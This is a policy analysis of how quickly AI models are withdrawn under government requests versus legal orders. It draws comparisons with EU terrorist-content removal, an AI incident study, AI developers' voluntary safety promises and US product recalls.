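Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT shows how existing law can speed up a decision by letting one official act before colleagues review it. On 20 March that year, a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. On 31 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an order that OpenAI immediately stop processing Italian users' data, as AGI (2023) reported. The authority's president had issued the order alone the day before, under an urgent procedure, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

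OpenAI complied with the order in about one day. On 1 April, The Decoder (2023) reported that Sam Altman had promised the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator had taken ten days after the breach to issue the order, so faster compliance would have shortened the process very little.

ChatGPT took four weeks to return. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice dated 12 April, gave OpenAI until 30 April to explain its use of personal data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training. The service was back on 28 April, according to Fortune (2023). Some conditions had later deadlines, including a system for verifying ages by 30 September, so the regulator did not require all the work to be complete before the service returned.

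### DeepSeek, Gemma and Grok

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, faced an order in Italy and a request in South Korea within about two weeks of each other. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave the company 20 days to explain what it did with users' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The order may not have ended the service. In June, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about false answers, which would have made little sense if Italians could no longer use it.

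In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law. The Personal Information Protection Commission advised it to suspend the app while it fixed the problems, and on 15 February DeepSeek stopped new downloads. The suspension was quick but partial, since people who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April. DeepSeek's attitude to each country's law probably mattered more than whether it had received an order, although the Korean regulator could also have used its powers if DeepSeek had refused.

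Google reacted quickly to a politician who had no power to give it orders. On 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to the company that its model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. She told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. By 1 November, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, saying it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still reach Gemma through the API, and because it is an open-weight model, existing copies kept working. Google may have moved so fast because it gave up very little.

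xAI had more to lose when users of its chatbot Grok began editing photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which spread on its social network X. On 2 January 2026 the Indian government gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about them. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation. On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which British ministers considered inadequate.

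Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That day X said it would stop all users, including paying ones, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still sometimes get such images. Because so many governments acted at once, nobody can tell which of them prompted X's change, or whether X would have made it anyway.

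The Indonesian and Malaysian governments had internet providers cut off access, so they did not have to wait for xAI to decide, as they would have with a request or an order to the company. However, a block protects only one country, and users can often get round it by routing their traffic through another.

| Case | Demand | Response | Time taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order announced 31 March 2023 | OpenAI withdrew it from Italy by 1 April | About a day | 28 April 2023 |
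| DeepSeek, Italy | Order of 30 January 2025 | App already gone from stores; company denied that EU law applied | No clear compliance | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Regulator's advice, mid-February 2025 | New downloads suspended on 15 February | A day or so | 28 April 2025 |
| Gemma in AI Studio | Senator's letter of 30 October 2025 | Removed by 1 November | One to two days | API access never stopped |
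| Grok images, UK | Regulator's demand of 5 January 2026 | Limited to subscribers on 9 January; wider restriction on 14 January | Four and nine days | Grok stayed online |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | State blocks of 10 and 11 January 2026 | No agreement needed from xAI | Probably hours | Malaysia 23 January; Indonesia 1 February |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, request | 12 June 2026, with a 90-minute deadline | Anthropic declined | None | None |
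| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, order | 12 June 2026, 5:21 p.m. | Offline by about 10 p.m. | Under five hours | Mythos 5 partly on 26 June; Fable 5 on 1 July |

When a company was willing to act, requests worked about as fast as orders. Orders were faster when the company was unwilling, as Anthropic was on 12 June. DeepSeek's conduct in Italy suggests that an order loses this advantage if the company does not accept that the law applies to it.

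However, the stakes in these cases varied widely. Google lost a page on a developers' website, OpenAI lost access to one country for four weeks, and Anthropic lost its newest product worldwide. The regulators' concerns ranged from privacy notices to cyberweapons. The cases are also a selected sample, because they became known only when something visible happened. A request that a company quietly granted or ignored may leave no dates to compare.

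### One-hour orders and voluntary referrals

The closest large comparison in technology is the EU's removal of terrorist content. Since June 2022, national authorities have been able to order a hosting provider, such as a social network or file-sharing site, to remove a terrorist post or video within one hour of receiving the order. They can also send a "referral", which asks the provider to check the content against its own rules. According to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, authorities may choose either tool, but the provider makes the final decision after a referral.

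EU member states request the removal of terrorist content far more often than they order it. They sent almost 190,000 referrals and issued just over 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 55 referrals for every order, according to a European Commission evaluation described in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026).

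Official compliance figures come from that evaluation and three other reports. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers the law's first eighteen months. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that can fine providers, covers 2025. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) covers the Netherlands.

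| Place and period | Orders | Result | Referrals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, to the end of 2023 | At least 349 | Ten missed the one-hour limit | At least 14,615 from July 2023 | No rate given |
| EU, July 2023 to October 2026 | Over 3,400 | 92% removed, as of April 2025 | Almost 190,000 | No rate given |
| Germany, 2025 | 245 | 99.2% carried out | 29,792 | 93.2% removed |
| Netherlands, 2024 and 2025 | About 330 | Almost all within the hour | None | None |

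Only the German figures allow a direct comparison, and the gap of six percentage points is hard to interpret. The police often send an order because a provider has ignored a referral, so orders tend to go to less cooperative providers, which would make the advantage of an order look smaller than it is. But the referrals cover all kinds of criminal content, some of it on services outside the EU, while the orders cover only terrorist content. This probably makes referrals look worse than they would on the same material.

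The figures are even less informative about how fast referrals work. The 93.2% includes both content that disappeared within minutes and content that took far longer, and the report gives no breakdown. Providers have no duty to process referrals around the clock. The German police wait two working days before checking whether suspected terrorist content is gone, and issue an order if necessary. If a provider ignores a referral sent on a Friday evening, the order may therefore not come until Tuesday evening.

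Spain's first two removal orders show how an authority can save time by skipping a voluntary request. On 24 April 2023, Spain ordered Telegram to remove a document that glorified right-wing attacks and the Internet Archive to remove an Islamic State video. It chose orders over voluntary referrals partly because the matter was urgent. According to the European Commission, both items were gone in under an hour, even though neither provider then had a legal representative in the EU.

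After the Hamas attack of October 2023, German police first sent providers referrals, which are informal requests, about propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. When the providers did not act, the police issued 27 orders on three days that month, and the providers then blocked the content in the EU. This resembles the June 2026 sequence, in which a legal demand succeeded after an informal one had failed, although far less money was at stake in the German case.

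The possibility of an order may also make referrals work better. The Commission reports that providers became more responsive to referrals after the law took effect. In Germany, the share of referred content that providers removed rose from 87.4% in 2024 to 93.2% in 2025, while the number of orders fell from 482 to 245. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in orders to providers removing more content at the request stage. The calculation about background threats predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the threat of an order caused it, because the Digital Services Act, which also covers illegal content, took effect over the same years, and providers' own filters may have improved.

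### The slow part comes before the order

The Dutch authority relies only on orders, and its evaluators found that most of the delay comes before it sends one. Staff search for content by hand. Several reviewers then usually assess each item, considering its context and the author's freedom of expression. The authority must also check with the police that removing it will not disrupt an investigation. The content stays online throughout, and the one-hour time limit starts only when the provider receives the order.

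The authority estimates that about three-quarters of the content its staff flag never leads to an order. Some of it does not clearly meet the legal definition of terrorist content, and some disappears before an order is ready. The evaluators recommend that the government examine whether to add referrals, which can shorten processing and give providers more time to respond. Opponents fear that referrals would weaken legal safeguards and shift decisions from public authorities to private platforms.

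In Tarn's case, the Dutch rules cut the switching-off time to an hour but made *L* long. A shutdown statute with a detailed trigger could do the same. H.R. 9917, for instance, sets no time limit for the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a covered incident has occurred.

The one-hour limit also works only if someone is there to receive the order. Many small providers, unlike large platforms, have no night staff, and the Dutch evaluators found that providers without a European office or representative are hard to reach. German officials send most of their orders through PERCI, a Europol system that carries both orders and referrals. No one has built an equivalent channel for AI withdrawals, but there are so few frontier developers that a list of phone numbers might be enough.

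Terrorist content is only a partial guide to AI. A platform loses almost nothing by removing a video, and the rest of its service keeps running. Officials can usually judge the video by watching it, but confirming a jailbreak takes testing, and showing that it adds to what attackers can already do takes more. High compliance with the one-hour rule is therefore good evidence that companies can act fast on a clear order, but weak evidence that a developer would take its main product offline as readily.

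Even in this simpler field, some quick decisions were wrong or at least hard to defend. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that German police received objections to six of their 2025 orders, and all the objections succeeded. Those six were only about 2% of the orders, but nobody objected to the rest, so the true share of mistakes may be higher.

### Incidents that nobody stopped

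All these comparisons concern cases in which someone tried to stop something. *The Law of Stop* also examines how often that happens, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Perez took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, used 80 to develop his coding rules, and had the other 1,400 coded. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

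Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read every incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set before that stage, and decided the disputed cases about autonomous systems or physical harm himself.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit did not count, nor did a withdrawal after the harm was complete. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

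| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

Courts and agencies ordered 99 of the stops, and 76 came from private decisions. These counts do not establish whether orders work better than requests, because some private decisions may have followed a government's request or a fear of regulation, and the published categories do not separate those from decisions a company made entirely on its own. Perez also did not measure how long each stop took.

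Perez then examined the 972 incidents in which no one stopped the system. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. If he is right, a legal duty could help in many more cases than better shutdown technology could.

The share of cases in which the missing element was legal varied widely by type of harm and by how autonomous the system was. It was 92% for economic harm and 83% for informational harm, such as defamation, but only 20% for physical harm, where the missing element could instead be technical, such as a sensor that lets a car detect a lorry. The share was 87% for systems that could not act autonomously and 14% for agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

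The finding about legal authority is also the least certain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. He notes that kappa looks low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

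The models can also be wrong when they agree. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding in five. He deposited his hypotheses and rules in a research registry, under embargo, only after both models had finished coding, but before he resolved the disagreements across the whole set.

One of Perez's coding rules has a large effect. It classes deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the law mainly lacked a duty to remove them and a remedy that worked across borders. He acknowledges that a reader who emphasizes the difficulty of screening such content in advance would call many of these gaps technical.

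The line between an unused stop and a missing legal power is also blurry. Perez treats a stop as available if anyone could have activated it. Yet he counts COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, as a legal gap, even though the courts that heard challenges to it could presumably have stopped relying on its scores. The developer of a hosted model can nearly always switch it off. On a strict reading, many of the 506 cases might therefore belong with those in which someone could have acted but did not. A legal power to compel the developer would still help in such cases, but a persuasive request might too.

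The database collects reported failures, so it is less likely to include a dangerous system that someone stopped quietly and early. The 80% figure for its incidents therefore probably overstates how often dangerous AI in general goes unstopped.

Few of the incidents involved anything like a dangerous frontier model. In 35 cases a stop was possible but absent, and 30 of these lacked the technology. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether officials trying to stop a software agent would more often lack a legal power or a working switch.

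## Whether developers keep voluntary promises when they are costly

Companies that were willing to act on a government's request often did so within a day or two. Officials who rely on requests also need to know whether a developer would still agree if withdrawing a model would cost it a lot of money. No leading developer is known to have promised to withdraw a model on request, so the nearest evidence comes from developers' other safety promises, some of which became expensive to keep.

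### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments by asking 30 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

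The sixteen companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results on individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
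| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company describes what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. The promise to share information matters most for withdrawal, because officials cannot ask a company to withdraw a model if they don't know it is dangerous.

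Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, but half the companies do not make models that produce either. The average among the eight that do was 83.9%. Protecting model weights from theft had the lowest average, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is consistent with its other results, because no company earned all three available points, so the five that scored above zero earned at most ten of the 48 points, or 20.8%.

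A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to reveal how they guard their weights. Some points were also generous. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that its encryption prevents the detection of child abuse on its platforms. The scores also don't show which actions companies took because of the commitments and which they would have taken anyway.

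The study measures public disclosure, so officials can learn little from it about how a company would behave in an emergency. A company could publish excellent safety reports and still refuse to take its main product offline. The White House gave nobody the job of monitoring the commitments, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic design flaw. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, describing what they have done to meet each commitment.

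### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker from around the time of the deadline by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists eleven companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was only a draft. Ten of the eleven were among the sixteen original signatories, and Magic joined the commitments in February 2025. On 19 February, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that companies had fallen short of their promises.

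Nvidia published a framework later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published policies as of December 2025. The list does not include Mistral AI, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, or the Chinese companies Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

Publishing a framework is one of the easier promises for a developer to keep, yet eight signatories had not done so a year and a half after the Seoul summit. The leading American developers, whose models a government is most likely to want withdrawn, did publish theirs. But publishing a framework does not show whether a developer would keep the harder promise made at Seoul, which was not to deploy a model if it cannot bring the model's risks below its own threshold.

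### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not build the safeguards in time. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the policy.

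Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The company also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. It added that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND, for instance, describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

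In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain the collective action problem behind these reasons. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, it would fall behind, and less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would mean expensive work or a pause.

Critics were not persuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective,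 it should push harder for regulation.

Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive about the change as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The promise had also been weaker than many people thought. Since the policy's second version, in October 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new version did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

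Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. But it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must let outsiders review a report only in narrow circumstances. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its own version history.

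Anthropic can say it never broke its promise, because it rewrote the promise before it came due. That would be little help to a government that had relied on the promise, because it was supposed to hold when safeguards were hard to build and competitors were catching up, and Anthropic gave those same conditions as reasons for dropping it. The change also leaves Anthropic's policy weaker than the pledge it signed in Seoul.

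### The NSA's request about cryptography

While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep internet traffic secure. The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier.

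On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a request. They wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

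The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the developers to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. It also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, which suggests that officials make more such demands than the public knows about. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

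If the press reports are right, the companies may have paused quietly, refused, or agreed to restrict access while continuing the research. Anthropic published other cryptography results on 30 November, apparently after the request. This is only weak evidence that it refused, because it may have finished the work earlier or cleared the publication with officials.

Both companies did keep one promise they made in 2023, which was to work toward telling governments about dangerous capabilities. They reported these weaknesses even though doing so might lead officials to restrict their research. Officials still appeal to such promises. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed" in the White House accord of September.

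### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have not had long to study AI developers' promises, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public's trust in chemical companies collapsed. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

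The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Much like the Seoul signatories, each company set its own targets. It also assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never expelled one.

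In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size in its part of the industry would normally emit.

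Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their emissions no faster than before, while non-members began reducing theirs faster. In some of the statistical models, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' progress, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

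The researchers suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen" by making clean and dirty companies look alike, so a poor performer could enjoy the programme's reputation without doing the work. They cannot rule out other explanations, such as members reporting their emissions more accurately. The programme may also have improved things they did not measure, such as worker safety.

After the study, the industry made Responsible Care stricter by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining companies that broke the rules. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) reports later research suggesting that these changes helped. King has an interest in this account because he credits his own study with prompting the reform.

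### What makes a promise hold

King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and the regulator inspected each time and once ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that promises like these may need to be enforced with penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge whether companies are keeping them.

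An invented example shows why monitoring, penalties and rivals' behaviour matter together. Suppose a developer called Tarn has promised to pause any model it cannot make safe. Pausing costs Tarn $50 million if its three rivals must pause too, but $200 million if they carry on and take its customers. If Tarn secretly breaks the promise, outsiders have a 40% chance of finding out, and the resulting scandal would cost it $150 million.

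Breaking the promise therefore costs Tarn $60 million on average. If the same terms bind its rivals, pausing costs less than that, so Tarn keeps its promise. If its rivals are not bound, Tarn saves $140 million by breaking it. Perfect monitoring would raise the average cost of breaking the promise to $150 million, and a $100 million fine without better monitoring would raise it to $100 million. Neither change alone would make Tarn pause if its rivals do not, but both together would, because they raise the average cost to $250 million.

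The September accord meets some of these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the same terms, which Basu reports include outside evaluators. But the accord has no announced penalty and doesn't bind Chinese developers.

Frontier AI, like the nuclear industry, has few companies, but they compete far more fiercely than nuclear operators did. It also has no equivalent of the emissions reports that King and Lenox used to check the chemical companies' claims. Anthropic's trouble with its own biology thresholds suggests that even a well-informed outsider might struggle to tell whether a developer had broken a promise.

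### Promises that developers kept

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a developer will keep a promise that takes real work. Its old policy required stricter protection once a model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company built new classifiers to meet that standard and activated the safeguards in May 2025. It says it applied them even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, says this took considerable effort. But Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, and it did not have to stop selling anything.

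OpenAI gave up slightly more in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber capabilities at first. OpenAI still planned to release the rest of the model broadly soon afterwards. It also had other reasons for caution, since it was preparing to go public and the government had shut down Anthropic's best models less than three months earlier.

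## What product recalls show about voluntary and ordered withdrawal

There have been too few AI cases so far to show how often companies agree when officials ask them to withdraw a profitable product. Recalls of food, cars and household goods provide a much longer record. For decades, US agencies have asked companies to take back dangerous products, and they have rarely gone on to order a recall.

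| Products | Agency | Can it order a recall? | How often it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most food | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, since 2011 | First order in April 2018 |
| Meat and poultry | Department of Agriculture | No, but it can withdraw its inspectors | Never |
| Vehicles and their parts | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Yes, after an investigation and a chance to comment | April 2026 order was the first in decades |
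| Most household goods | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Yes, but it has to bring a case against the company | Rarely |

The Department of Agriculture cannot order a recall, but it has a lot of leverage because it can close a meat plant by withdrawing the federal inspectors the plant legally needs to operate. Closing a plant stops new production but does not bring back meat already in shops, which officials can only detain or ask a court to seize. The Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic in a similar way in June 2026.

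### The duty behind a "voluntary" recall

Manufacturers began 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment in the United States in 2025. They started 88% without NHTSA's involvement, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The other 12%, about 120 recalls, followed an NHTSA investigation, but the agency ordered none of them. Even when NHTSA has published an initial defect finding, the case has usually ended in a voluntary recall or another settlement.

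These figures are a poor guide to how AI developers would behave, because federal law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to report it, notify owners and fix it. A "voluntary" car recall is one that the company starts before officials order it to. Researchers often use a stricter definition. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, count a car recall as voluntary only if NHTSA had not opened an investigation first.

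A car recall also usually costs the company less than a withdrawal would, because most owners keep their cars and get a free repair. The nearest AI equivalent is adding a filter to a model that stays online.

### Food recalls before and after the 2011 law

Until 2011 the FDA could only ask the makers of most foods to recall them. The Food Safety Modernization Act then let it order recalls. The agency must first find a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It then sends the company a formal letter giving it a last chance to act voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and, after offering an informal hearing, to recall the product.

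By August 2016, the FDA had started this process only twice, once for pet food containing salmonella and once for a USPlabs dietary supplement containing an ingredient whose safety was unproven. HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that both companies first declined to recall their products, then recalled them without an order. USPlabs acted three days after it received the formal letter.

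The third company, Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas, sold kratom, a plant powder with opioid-like effects, and several of its products tested positive for salmonella. The company did not respond when the FDA asked for a recall, so on 3 April 2018 the agency issued its first mandatory food recall order, as Kaur and Ellison (2018) describe in *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*.

Three cases are too few to calculate a success rate, but USPlabs's reversal resembles Anthropic's on 12 June. Each company declined an informal request and complied soon after a letter with legal consequences. The FDA's letter was milder than Lutnick's because it only warned that an order could follow.

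### Slow recalls despite the power to order

The FDA's power to order food recalls did not ensure that they began quickly. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015. Half of the companies took 29 days or more to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard, and the average was 57 days. The slowest, a supplement maker that disputed whether its product was illegal, took 303 days and gave away free samples for more than eight months of that time.

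The auditors chose complicated and risky recalls, so their averages do not describe food recalls in general. In a statement quoted by Just Food, the FDA put the average at less than a week for thousands of recalls in nearly the same period. Both figures can be right, since most companies acted quickly when asked. The power to order a recall mattered for the few that did not, and the agency was slow to use it in those cases.

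In one of those cases, the FDA learned of listeria in cheese from Oasis Brands 81 days before all the affected products were recalled. The owner had agreed to halt distribution, but then had more cheese packaged and shipped despite knowing about a positive test. PBS's *Audit* reports that investigators linked the outbreak to a baby's death, two miscarriages and nine illnesses. The owner later went to prison for 15 months. If Tarn promised to take its jailbroken model offline, officials could check within minutes by sending the model a prompt, though they might miss access through a reseller or a private contract.

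Much of the delay came from the evidence the law required. The FDA could not legally start the process that leads to a recall order until its scientists had completed a written evaluation of the health hazard. The auditors found 14 recalls that needed a new evaluation, and in 12 of them the company recalled the product before the scientists had finished. For those 12, the median time from learning of the hazard to completing the evaluation was 111 days. Some of that time did no harm, because the scientists had less reason to hurry once a recall was under way.

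FDA staff also disagreed about how much proof they needed. Some thought "reasonable probability" required "water tight" evidence, while others would have accepted less. Reluctant companies were slow to hand over information, and the agency felt it needed a stronger case against companies that resisted. In a salmonella case involving nut butter, at least 14 people fell ill. The company agreed to a recall after 161 days, and the FDA finished its evaluation after 222.

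A regulator may also fail to see the danger. General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 but did not recall the cars until 2014, even though it had a legal duty to report the defect and NHTSA had the power to order a recall throughout that period. NHTSA considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010 but saw no clear trend either time. GM later agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding the defect.

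### ARC's refusal to recall its airbag inflators

In 2023 ARC Automotive of Tennessee refused to recall tens of millions of its airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill airbags with gas. NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2015 after two of them burst and injured drivers. The agency suspected that welding debris could block the gas outlet, so that pressure builds until the canister explodes.

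ARC and its customers agreed to test inflators from scrapyards. NHTSA's statisticians calculated that if 459 inflators of one type all fired safely, they could be 99% confident that at least 99% of that type would do so. If one inflator in 100 were faulty, the chance of 459 in a row firing safely would be 0.99^459, or just under 1%. ARC tested 459 of each of two types, and none of the 918 ruptured.

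The 918 tests could rule out a common defect but not a rare one. If one inflator in a million were faulty, the tests would miss the defect more than 99.9% of the time. With tens of millions of inflators on the road, a defect that rare could still kill people.

On 27 April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC to recall 67 million airbag inflators. ARC Automotive (2023) refused two weeks later. It argued that seven ruptures in the United States were isolated manufacturing faults, and that the agency was asking it to prove a negative. It also argued that the law makes carmakers responsible for recalling parts they install in new cars, so nobody could compel ARC to conduct a recall. But seven ruptures in 67 million inflators understates the danger in a crash, because most airbags never deploy.

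Meanwhile, General Motors was recalling about 994,000 vehicles with one variant of the inflator, after three ruptures in its Chevrolet Traverse. One rupture killed a mother of ten in a minor crash in 2021. NHTSA did not get the recall it had requested, but General Motors, which had the clearest pattern of failures, did act on a smaller scale.

NHTSA issued an initial decision in September 2023 that the inflators were defective. That December, GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and others opposed a recall, calling the risk exceedingly small, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. The agency confirmed its finding in the Federal Register (2024), putting the total at about 51 million inflators in 49 million vehicles. The 13 carmakers that made the vehicles would have to carry out any recall. By then the agency knew of one death and at least seven injuries in the United States.

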